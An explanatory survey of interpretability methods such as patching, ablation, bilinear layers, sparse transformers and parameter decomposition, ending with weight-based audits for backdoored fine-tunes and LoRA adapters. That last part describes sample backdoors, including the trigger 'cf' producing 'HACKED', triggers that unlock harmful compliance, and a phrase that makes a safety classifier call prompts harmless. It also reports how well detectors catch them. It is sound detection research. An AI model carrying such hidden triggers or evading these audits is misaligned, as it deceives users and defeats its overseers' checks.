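One name-copying head, the ninth in layer 9, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, at 2.575. Its noising effect was 0.294, the twelfth largest. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, or −2.281. If an analyst had ranked this head first based on its weights, the denoising experiment would confirm that ranking, but the noising experiment would seem to contradict it.

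Using only similar prompts, or only denoising, hides other heads. Nine heads help detect that a name has appeared twice, and their output is useful only if later heads receive the rest of the clean information. Their denoising effects were therefore close to zero, although all nine ranked in the top 26 under noising. Similar prompts made by swapping the names both contain a repeated name, and noising with them would have left four of the nine out of the top 26.

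Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the difference between the two logits by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already disabled, so their combined effect favoured the correct name in the first case and the wrong name in the second.

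The study also supports the idea that self-repair comes partly from heads opposing the right answer less strongly. Head 7 in layer 10 normally works against the right answer, with an effect of −1.25. After the researchers disabled the main name-copying heads, its effect was +0.27. By contrast, three of the heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Heads labelled "backup" therefore respond quite differently from one another. The result may depend on the replacement value, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from other prompts, while Gong and colleagues used zeros.

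### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can also make a component look important when the model doesn't use it. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction within a component, chosen by optimisation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call the result an interpretability illusion.

This can happen even in a component whose activation has only two numbers. The first number differs between prompts, but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts read the second number, but it is always 0. Let the activation be (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B.

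1. Choose the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two numbers.
2. The activation's projection on v is 1/√2 on A and −1/√2 on B, a difference of √2.
3. Patching from A into B along v adds √2 × v = (1, 1).
4. The patched activation is (0, 1), so the second number has changed from 0 to 1, and later components respond.

Patching the entire activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect because the second number is still 0. Patching either number alone also has no effect. The diagonal patch has an effect only because it turns a real difference in the first number, which nothing downstream uses, into a change in the second, which normally never varies.

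GPT-2 Small's MLPs each have 3,072 neurons but write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in neuron space have no effect on the MLP's output. These directions make up the null space of the output weight matrix, the set of inputs it maps to zero, so an analyst can find them from the weights alone.

Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find directions that carry the order of the two names in the John and Mary task. They patched between prompts that differed only in that order and measured how much the preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

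| What they patched | Direction in the layer-8 MLP | Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its part in the null space | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, they approximated the null space with the directions that the name-copying heads' queries don't read.)

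Removing the part of the MLP direction that later components can't read eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Here the weights revealed the error in an intervention. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, although such an MLP can't have learned anything about names.

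The same thing happened with facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP could change a fact the model recalled, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, even in layers where patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues prove that every such patch is equivalent, for the token in question, to a small edit to the MLP's output weights. In their tests, the permanent edit changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way as the patch. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. A successful edit doesn't show that the model normally gets the fact from that layer.

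Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors, including Atticus Geiger, who also worked on the original paper, published a reply in 2024. They argue that this definition also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The reply weakens the case for rejecting a direction just because part of it lies in the null space. It is less convincing as a defense of the MLP direction above, because patching the whole component also failed to produce the effect.

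Makelov and colleagues still recommend patching directions, but in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send the same information around the patch. They also recommend checking more than the final answer.

### Different components with the same effect

Even a large, real effect does not show that a set of components is the only one responsible. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running summary of the text, called its state, instead of attending to earlier tokens. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token overwrites the state. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, about 5% of heads have gates that respond specifically to the marker at the start of a text.

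Suppressing these 254 heads raised the loss on the next few tokens much more than suppressing random heads did. It also reduced the model's success at retrieving a piece of information in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 attempts to none. These results seem to show that the heads are the mechanism for handling the start of a text.

Jiang and Zhang then selected heads by a different criterion, the strength of their activations. The new set shared only 13 heads with the first, about as many as expected by chance, but suppressing it had at least as large an effect. Since suppressing either set was very harmful, the model may need both, perhaps because they do successive parts of the same job. This differs from self-repair, where each set would back up the other and suppressing one would do little harm. If a weight reading had picked out the second set and an ablation the first, both would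 have been right.

The effect also depended on what the researchers changed inside the heads. They had identified the first set by its gates, but disturbing the input-dependent part of those gates changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads matter, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that they matter because of the gate signal used to identify them.

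### Checking which measure is wrong

When a component has large weights but no measured effect, it makes sense to try other replacement values before discounting the weights. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads in GPT-2 Small with four replacements: zero, the average activation, an activation from another prompt or position, and random noise with a realistic mean and spread. Ordinary ablation ranked a known backup above another head 60% of the time with zeros and 75% with averages. Conditional co-ablation did so between 94% and 97% of the time for all four. If a result changes greatly with the replacement value, it is weak evidence against what the weights suggest.

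Joint ablation is the next step, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers need a way to choose which components to remove together, and stored weights can help. Gong and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the right name and whose output-value weights copy names. They then split these heads by how much each contributes directly to the answer in the intact model. The three that contributed most were exactly the known main heads, and three of the five that contributed least were known backups.

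Single ablations ranked those five heads slightly worse than chance would. But once the main heads were gone, removing one of the five lowered the preference for the right name by 0.197 on average, while removing a comparable head from the same layer raised it by 0.062. So the weights, together with activations from the intact model, identified backup heads that single ablations had missed.

If a component instead has unremarkable weights but a large measured effect, the first thing to check is whether the intervention kept activations within their natural range. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along a direction that influences the name-copying heads. This output hardly depended on the order of the names in the intact model, but depended strongly on it after the patch. Checking each dimension separately isn't always enough, because an average of many activations can look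 ordinary in every dimension and still be a combination that no text produces.

The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on the artificial value it uses. In an earlier version of Mamba, Jiang and Zhang set the gates of the same channels to zero in one experiment and to one in another. In the smallest model, setting them to zero raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than for random channels, while setting them to one raised it by 26.62 nats more. They interpret the larger figure as evidence that the effect runs through the model's gating, but it could also reflect damage from holding so many gates at a value they wouldn't normally stay at.

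Random controls can separate a specific effect from general damage, provided they closely match the original intervention. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads in GPT-2 Small and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these groups did not reveal the backup heads. A known backup scored above another head only about 40% of the time, compared with 94% after removing the main heads.

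They also held the normalisation factors at their original values, to test whether the backups only seemed to grow because the ablation had rescaled everything else. The figure rose to 98%, so rescaling could not explain the result. These controls make it much more likely that the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads.

Ablation and patching are better at confirming that a component with large weights matters than at showing that it doesn't. A single joint ablation can show that a seemingly useless component matters, but researchers can't practically run enough of them to rule out a backup they never thought to remove.

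## Models built or decomposed so their weights can be read

Stored weights are a poor guide to influence partly because nonlinear steps change how much each weight affects the output, and partly because superposition spreads features across many weights. Researchers have tried to reduce both problems by changing how they build, train or describe networks. Some use an MLP layer simple enough to analyse exactly, some train models in which nearly all weights are zero, and some split a trained model's matrices into parts that are easier to interpret than single entries.

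### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the Swish function. It computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and then applies an output matrix. Each neuron's activation is therefore (w · x) × (v · x). In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) showed how to interpret such layers from their weights. They found that removing Swish gave equal loss for the same training time and marginally worse loss for the same amount of data.

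In a bilinear layer, each pair of inputs has a fixed interaction, although no single connection has a fixed strength, because the inputs multiply each other. The interactions for all outputs form a third-order tensor (a three-dimensional table of numbers) that describes the layer exactly for every input. Choosing one output direction, such as a token's column in the unembedding, reduces the tensor to a matrix Q, and the output in that direction is xᵀQx. Q doesn't depend on the arbitrary relative scale of the two read vectors, w and v, because multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves their product unchanged.

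With 768 inputs, Q covers 295,296 distinct pairs, too many to read one by one. Pearce and colleagues therefore rewrite it using its eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which are directions at right angles to each other, and their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

In this form, each term depends on only one eigenvector. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the output.

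A hypothetical neuron has two inputs, x₁ for a negation such as "not" and x₂ for negative sentiment, and outputs x₁ × x₂. Its eigenvalues are +0.5, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −0.5, for (1, −1)/√2, so the output equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Negative sentiment only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
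| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either input alone activates both terms equally and they cancel, so the neuron responds only when both inputs are present.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer transformer trained on simple stories. One feature fires on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its two largest eigenvalues by magnitude, 0.62 and −0.66, were well separated from the rest. An estimate from these two terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. They chose this example because it was clear, but in three models with 6 to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. These figures measure how well the eigenvectors reproduce a feature's activation, not how much the feature affects the model's predictions.

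Pearce and colleagues tested influence more directly in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Without running the model, they used the eigenvectors for one digit to construct a faint pattern meant to make the model mistake other digits for that one. Adding the pattern to images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, so they had correctly predicted the result of an intervention from the weights.

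The method is harder to apply to deep language models. It needs meaningful output directions, and for middle layers Pearce and colleagues took these from sparse autoencoders, which require text to train. The tensor also describes only one layer, so it doesn't capture how attention and normalisation affect that layer's input and what happens to its output. An eigenvector may also represent more than one concept.

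Guy Dar's *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* argues that part of the analysis of bilinear layers may carry over to SwiGLU, which most current models use. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is the bilinear one multiplied by σ(g), which lies between 0 and 1. As an input x is scaled up, each σ(g) approaches 0 or 1, so the layer keeps some neurons' contributions and drops the others. For −x, it keeps exactly the ones it dropped for x. The strengths kept for x and −x therefore add up to the bilinear strength, and at least one of them is half of it or more. For example, if a direction has a bilinear strength of 10, measured as output divided by the squared length of the input, and SwiGLU keeps 7 for x, it keeps 3 for −x.

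The proof requires the input to grow without limit, but normalisation keeps it at a standard size. SwiGLU may also have stronger directions that the bilinear analysis misses. Dar's argument therefore gives a reason to examine strong bilinear directions in an existing model, but it can't be used to calculate their effect on real text.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI kept the nonlinear steps and removed connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Ordinary magnitude pruning also removes the smallest weights, but here the remaining weights could adapt during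 training.

In a weight-sparse model, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few dimensions, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many dimensions. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of weight sparsity is that we can be certain interactions are sparse and none of them come from interference weights.

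Gao and colleagues looked for circuits on 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest set of neurons and other small units that could do the task while every other unit stayed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ones with mostly nonzero weights) that had the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

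The clearest circuit closes a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. One neuron in the first MLP fires on both single and double opening quotation marks.
2. Another neuron there has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.
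4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

This circuit uses 9 connections, and its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could work out the circuit without any data from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, because its six main channels have 283 connections and units left out of the simplified description add another 1,217.

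The bracket circuit did lead to a successful prediction, however. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. As predicted, long nested lists caused this error, even in the unpruned model. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by placing an extra open bracket in an earlier comment.

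Weight-sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as a challenge.

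They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary signs that the two models represent some information in similar ways.

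### Interpreting single weights

Sparse training might also make single weights interpretable without researchers first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests this by deleting one weight, finding the tokens where predictions change most, and having a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule is Python code that can refer only to the tokens.

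To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else should recover very little. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of all tokens, restoring the weight at those tokens recovers at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25%.

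On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% for a dense model trained on the same stories, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another dense model. In OpenAI's model, one neuron that fires on numbers had nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for several of them referred to numbers with different digit counts.

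Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may be due to measurement, because deleting one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is harder to separate from noise. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always ranked higher. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and finding them requires ablating the weight. A weight can therefore be interpretable in this sense even if no one can infer its role from its stored value.

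### Readable circuits that the full model does not use

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. Researchers showed this by repeating OpenAI's pruning experiments on small models trained on simple English stories. They confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But the same procedure found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

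Even for the pronoun task, one pruned circuit worked differently from the full model. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model attended equally to every token after pruning, and the circuit worked only because the remaining units carried almost no signal except on names. Some units also changed meaning. One activated negatively on female names after pruning but positively on male names in the full model.

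Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. The researchers pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it couldn't have relied mainly on the second rule. But the circuits often failed completely on these sentences, and different random starting points produced circuits that behaved very differently.

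Normalisation partly explains why the pruned circuits looked sufficient. Removing most units reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplifies whatever remains, and a few units can have a much larger effect than they had in the full model. Freezing the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It also improved their performance on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

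These results are strong evidence against treating a small circuit with low task loss as an explanation, but weaker evidence against sparse training. The flaw is in the pruning, and the replication replaced removed activations with zero instead of the averages Gao and colleagues used. Zeros produced smaller circuits, but averages might have produced more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues also warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The evidence for their bracket circuit goes beyond its size and task loss, because it correctly predicted new errors in the unpruned model.

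### Decomposing a trained model's parameters

Parameter decomposition aims to split an existing dense model into better units than its neurons, heads or single weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction, plus a remainder that makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix.

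Many such sums are possible, so VPD learns one in which the model needs as few parts as possible on any given text. An auxiliary network gives each part an importance score between 0 and 1 at every token. VPD must keep a part at full strength if its score is 1, but can scale it to any strength between zero and full if its score is 0. During training, VPD scales down the less important parts, both at random and in combinations chosen to change the output the most. It adjusts the parts and scores to keep the output close to the original model's in both cases.

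The harmful combinations matter because contributions can cancel. If a test only removed two opposing parts together, both would look unimportant. An adversary would remove just one, so VPD must count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts across 24 matrices, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many parts, the number in use barely changed, which suggests that VPD doesn't create extra parts just because more are allowed. However, its importance scores are not fully reliable. When the researchers searched for harmful ablations of supposedly unimportant parts, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 40.2 nats after 320.

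Their study of one sentence shows how much the choice of test matters when evaluating a circuit. After "The princess lost", the intact model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of parts that could produce this prediction, once without an adversary and once with one. The table shows the probability of "her" under different treatments of the parts outside each set.

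| Search method | Parts in the set | Other parts removed | Other parts weakened at random | Other parts weakened by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts give a plausible explanation of the prediction. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others detect the verb and promote pronouns. Together they assign the prediction a higher probability than the full model does. But they leave out parts that suppress other answers, which is why an adversary can reduce that probability almost to zero. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this casts some doubt on circuits found by most other methods. The adversarial result may overstate the problem, since it can depend on combinations of parts that never occur in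 an ordinary run. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that demanding complete robustness could rule out good explanations because of harmless noise.

In this decomposition, weights sometimes predict influence well. In one attention layer, the query part and key part with the largest norms were also the most often important. Judging by their weights, the two together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts had little effect. The weight-based score also needed the usual sign of each part's activation, measured on text, because the weights alone don't determine whether the interaction raises or lowers attention.

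Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also presents a successful edit as evidence that the parts are real. The researchers found a part that detects the eyes of an emoticon such as ":)" and changed its write vector to promote the letter "o", which made the model predict shocked faces. The paper, however, describes the example as cherry-picked. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

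### Factorising matrices into sparse parts

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that doesn't learn importance scores. It approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB, where most entries in A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others.

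Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) normally chooses the nonzero entries so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of real activations. In tests on single matrices from GPT-2 Small and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, its circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified version of VPD to reach the same task performance. Sparsity was important to this result, since two exact factorisations with dense parts needed more connections than SWD.

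The method can also replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, though the errors then accumulate. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. This is about the same loss as that of a model trained with sparse weights from the start, and fine-tuning used less than 1% as many tokens. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a low loss doesn't show that the new model performs each task in the same way as the original.

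Both methods rely on more than the weights. VPD learns its parts by running the model on text with different parts weakened. One version of SWD factorises a matrix without using text, but matching the stored weights more closely doesn't guarantee a lower language-model loss. With three quarters of the possible connections removed, this version reproduced the matrix with a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used activations. The activation-based version still had the lower loss, because it was more accurate in the directions that real activations use. Even for the version without text, Yan and colleagues used task prompts to rank the units and ablations to test them.

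## What an audit of parameters alone can establish

Even methods designed to make weights readable need text and ablations to confirm what they find. Some auditors still have good reasons to start without running the model. One is volume. Repositories such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, small files of changes to a base model's weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix it alters. The user adds their product to the original matrix, so the change is

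ΔW = BA.

An uploader can hide a backdoor in an adapter, a rule that changes the model's behaviour only when a certain trigger appears in the input. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the input contains "cf". Ordinary tests would miss this rule unless they happened to include "cf", but the rule has to be somewhere in the weights.

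Other auditors have a fine-tuned model and its base model but not the fine-tuning data, and want to know what the fine-tuning changed. Others are looking for behaviour so rare that no test set of practical size would trigger it.

### Which claims weights can support

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A has no direct path to B | Weights, if the connection is exactly zero or B comes first |
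| A can change B by at most a certain amount | Weights, plus a limit on the size of A's activation |
| A is worth testing | Weights |
| The model uses a strong link | Runs on text, then an intervention |
| A weak link is harmless | Interventions on varied inputs, or a very small upper bound |
| A supports the output rather than opposing it | Runs or interventions on the inputs in question |

A virtual weight of zero rules out only one path with certainty, and the component may still act through later layers or normalisation. Layer order rules out more, because nothing in layer 20 can affect layer 10 while the model processes the same token. When the model generates text, however, each token it produces becomes part of the next input, so layer 20 can influence layer 10 one step later.

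An audit of parameters can also establish with certainty an upper bound on how much fine-tuning changes a matrix's output for an input of a given length. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, its output for an input vector a changes by ΔW × a. The length of this change is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of a. For example, if the largest singular value is 0.02 and the input has length 50, the output changes by at most 1.

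However, bounds quickly become too loose to use. For example, a gated neuron might read a 4,096-dimensional stream that a common type of normalisation rescales to length 64. If both of its read vectors have length 1, g and u can each reach 64, so the activation can be at most 64 × 64 = 4,096. But for an input in a random direction, g and u are typically around 1. The bound is thousands of times larger than the usual activation, and it grows further with every layer.

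Because of gating, removing a weak inhibitor can switch a whole feature on, so a small weight doesn't show that a link is harmless. An auditor also can't determine the direction of an effect from parameters alone. Even the wiring score, which ranked components well in four chat models, couldn't distinguish those that supported the core neurons' signal from those that opposed it.

### A screening example

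Suppose a model has 10,000 connections, 200 of which matter, and an auditor tries to find the ones that matter by the size of their weights. Assume the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for the connections that matter and 1 for the rest. The auditor flags every connection whose weight exceeds a cut-off in absolute value.

| Cut-off | Flagged | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
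|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,233 | 123 | 3,110 | 77 |
| 2 | 509 | 63 | 446 | 137 |
| 3 | 53 | 27 | 26 | 173 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 191 |

No cut-off works well. At a cut-off of 2, seven of every eight flags are false alarms, and the auditor still misses two thirds of the connections that matter. At 4, nearly every flag is correct, but the auditor misses 95% of those connections.

Size carries information here. A cut-off of 2 catches 63 of the 200 connections that matter, compared with only 9 if size were unrelated to importance. But connections that don't matter outnumber those that do by 49 to 1, so even if only a small share of them exceed the cut-off, they make up most of the list.

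These numbers are invented, but two of the assumptions roughly match the tiny transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Its virtual weights roughly follow a bell curve, and about 2.4% of them provide 90% of the benefit to the loss. That model doesn't support the factor of two, which would be too generous for some groups of its weights.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

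An auditor who also has the base model can subtract its weights and look only at what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a method called WeightWatch on this idea. It finds directions from the weights and then watches for them while the model runs:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, for the output matrix of each attention block and each MLP.
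2. Split each difference with the singular value decomposition and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

Step 4 has a predictable false alarm rate. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far on a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

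Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests, and models trained to "unlearn" a topic. For the second group, they aimed to flag questions about the unlearned topic.

| Fine-tuned models | Target cases flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
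| LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Rerouted away from harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

In the weakest backdoor case, the method flagged only 27% of prompts before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so those conversations had already widened the normal range. The method did much better in a repeat with other trigger words.

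Using the directions detected triggered prompts more reliably than using size alone. On five models with backdoors from poisoned feedback, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each, while a baseline that used only the size of the difference in activations caught between 11.5% and 97%. The useful direction isn't always the one that changed most. In one of these models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the others was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

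This is good evidence that an auditor can use weight differences to shortlist the right directions without any examples of the trigger. But the weights don't show which of the 1,280 directions is the backdoor, or whether there is one. WeightWatch has to run the model to raise a flag, and it raises one only when somebody uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried an open-ended audit, searching a large set of conversations for those with the most extreme values. They say this can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger.

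The open-ended audit did find a difference in emoji use. It ran a million conversations through chat models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, and a language model described what the extreme cases for each direction had in common. Emoji came up in 26 of the descriptions for Qwen but only one or two for each of the others. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The description counts therefore identified the model that used emoji most, but did not reveal the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

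A missing direction is weak evidence too. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the paper's samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics. The paper suggests that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. That may be right, but an auditor without the training data couldn't tell this case from one in which the method had missed something.

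Having the base model also matters. When the researchers applied the same decomposition directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Detecting tampered adapters

Adapter detectors go further and classify an adapter as clean or backdoored without running the model. They don't need the base model either, because an adapter is itself a weight difference. Their classifiers must first be trained on a collection of adapters with known labels.

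Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices an adapter changes in one layer. The largest singular value and the norm measure the size of the change, and the other three measure its shape, such as how much of it lies in a single direction. For each of three models, a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. None of the three classifiers made a mistake.

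Size was the least useful measure for detecting backdoored adapters. On its own, the norm had an average AUC (here the probability that a backdoored adapter scores as more suspicious than a clean one) of only 0.57 to 0.61, not far above guessing. The best shape statistic reached between 0.82 and 0.98, but a different statistic was best for each model.

In the Llama model, they also projected the strongest direction of one matrix onto the vocabulary to see whether the backdoor's output was readable there. A token from the "HACK" family appeared at an average rank of about 5 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, although the classifier still detected those adapters.

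If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the result is still statistically compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 6%. Even a 1% rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of a repository's 100,000 adapters are backdoored. A detector that catches 95% of them with a 1% false alarm rate will correctly flag 95 adapters and wrongly flag 999.

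Unfamiliar adapters are a bigger problem. *PEFTGuard* (2024) presents a detector that uses the full weight changes instead of summary statistics. It is almost perfect when the test adapters come from the same kind of attack and training method as its training examples. When it was trained on one attack and tested on another, its accuracy was 50% to 64% in 11 of 12 combinations. Averaging classifiers trained on three attacks at once raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

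*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector designed for new attacks. The detector summarises the singular values of the weight change separately for each attention head. The paper compares it with the other two detectors by leaving one of four attacks out of training each time. The table shows AUCs, and those for new attacks come from this comparison.

| Detector | Familiar attacks | New attacks | Unfamiliar training method (AdaLoRA) |
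|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.47 | Not tested |
| *PEFTGuard* | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two detectors. Pitzalis and colleagues tested a version of the first that pools the attention matrices into five numbers instead of keeping 20, and the adapters they tested it on change only two of the four matrices. They also limited the second detector to 24 hours of training, enough for almost three passes over the data.

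AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each weight change during training. The AUC of 0.00 in the last column means that every clean AdaLoRA adapter looked more suspicious than every backdoored one. The weights still separated the two groups perfectly, but in the opposite direction. Both detectors did very well once their training set included AdaLoRA adapters. An auditor who has no labelled examples from a new training method, however, cannot tell that the rankings are reversed.

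*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found similar failures with a simpler statistic. Lelle trained adapters to recognise malicious prompts and backdoored some of the adapters so that they called any prompt containing the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" harmless. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single number, measuring how much the size of the weight change varied across the model's matrices, separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the 4 clean ones.

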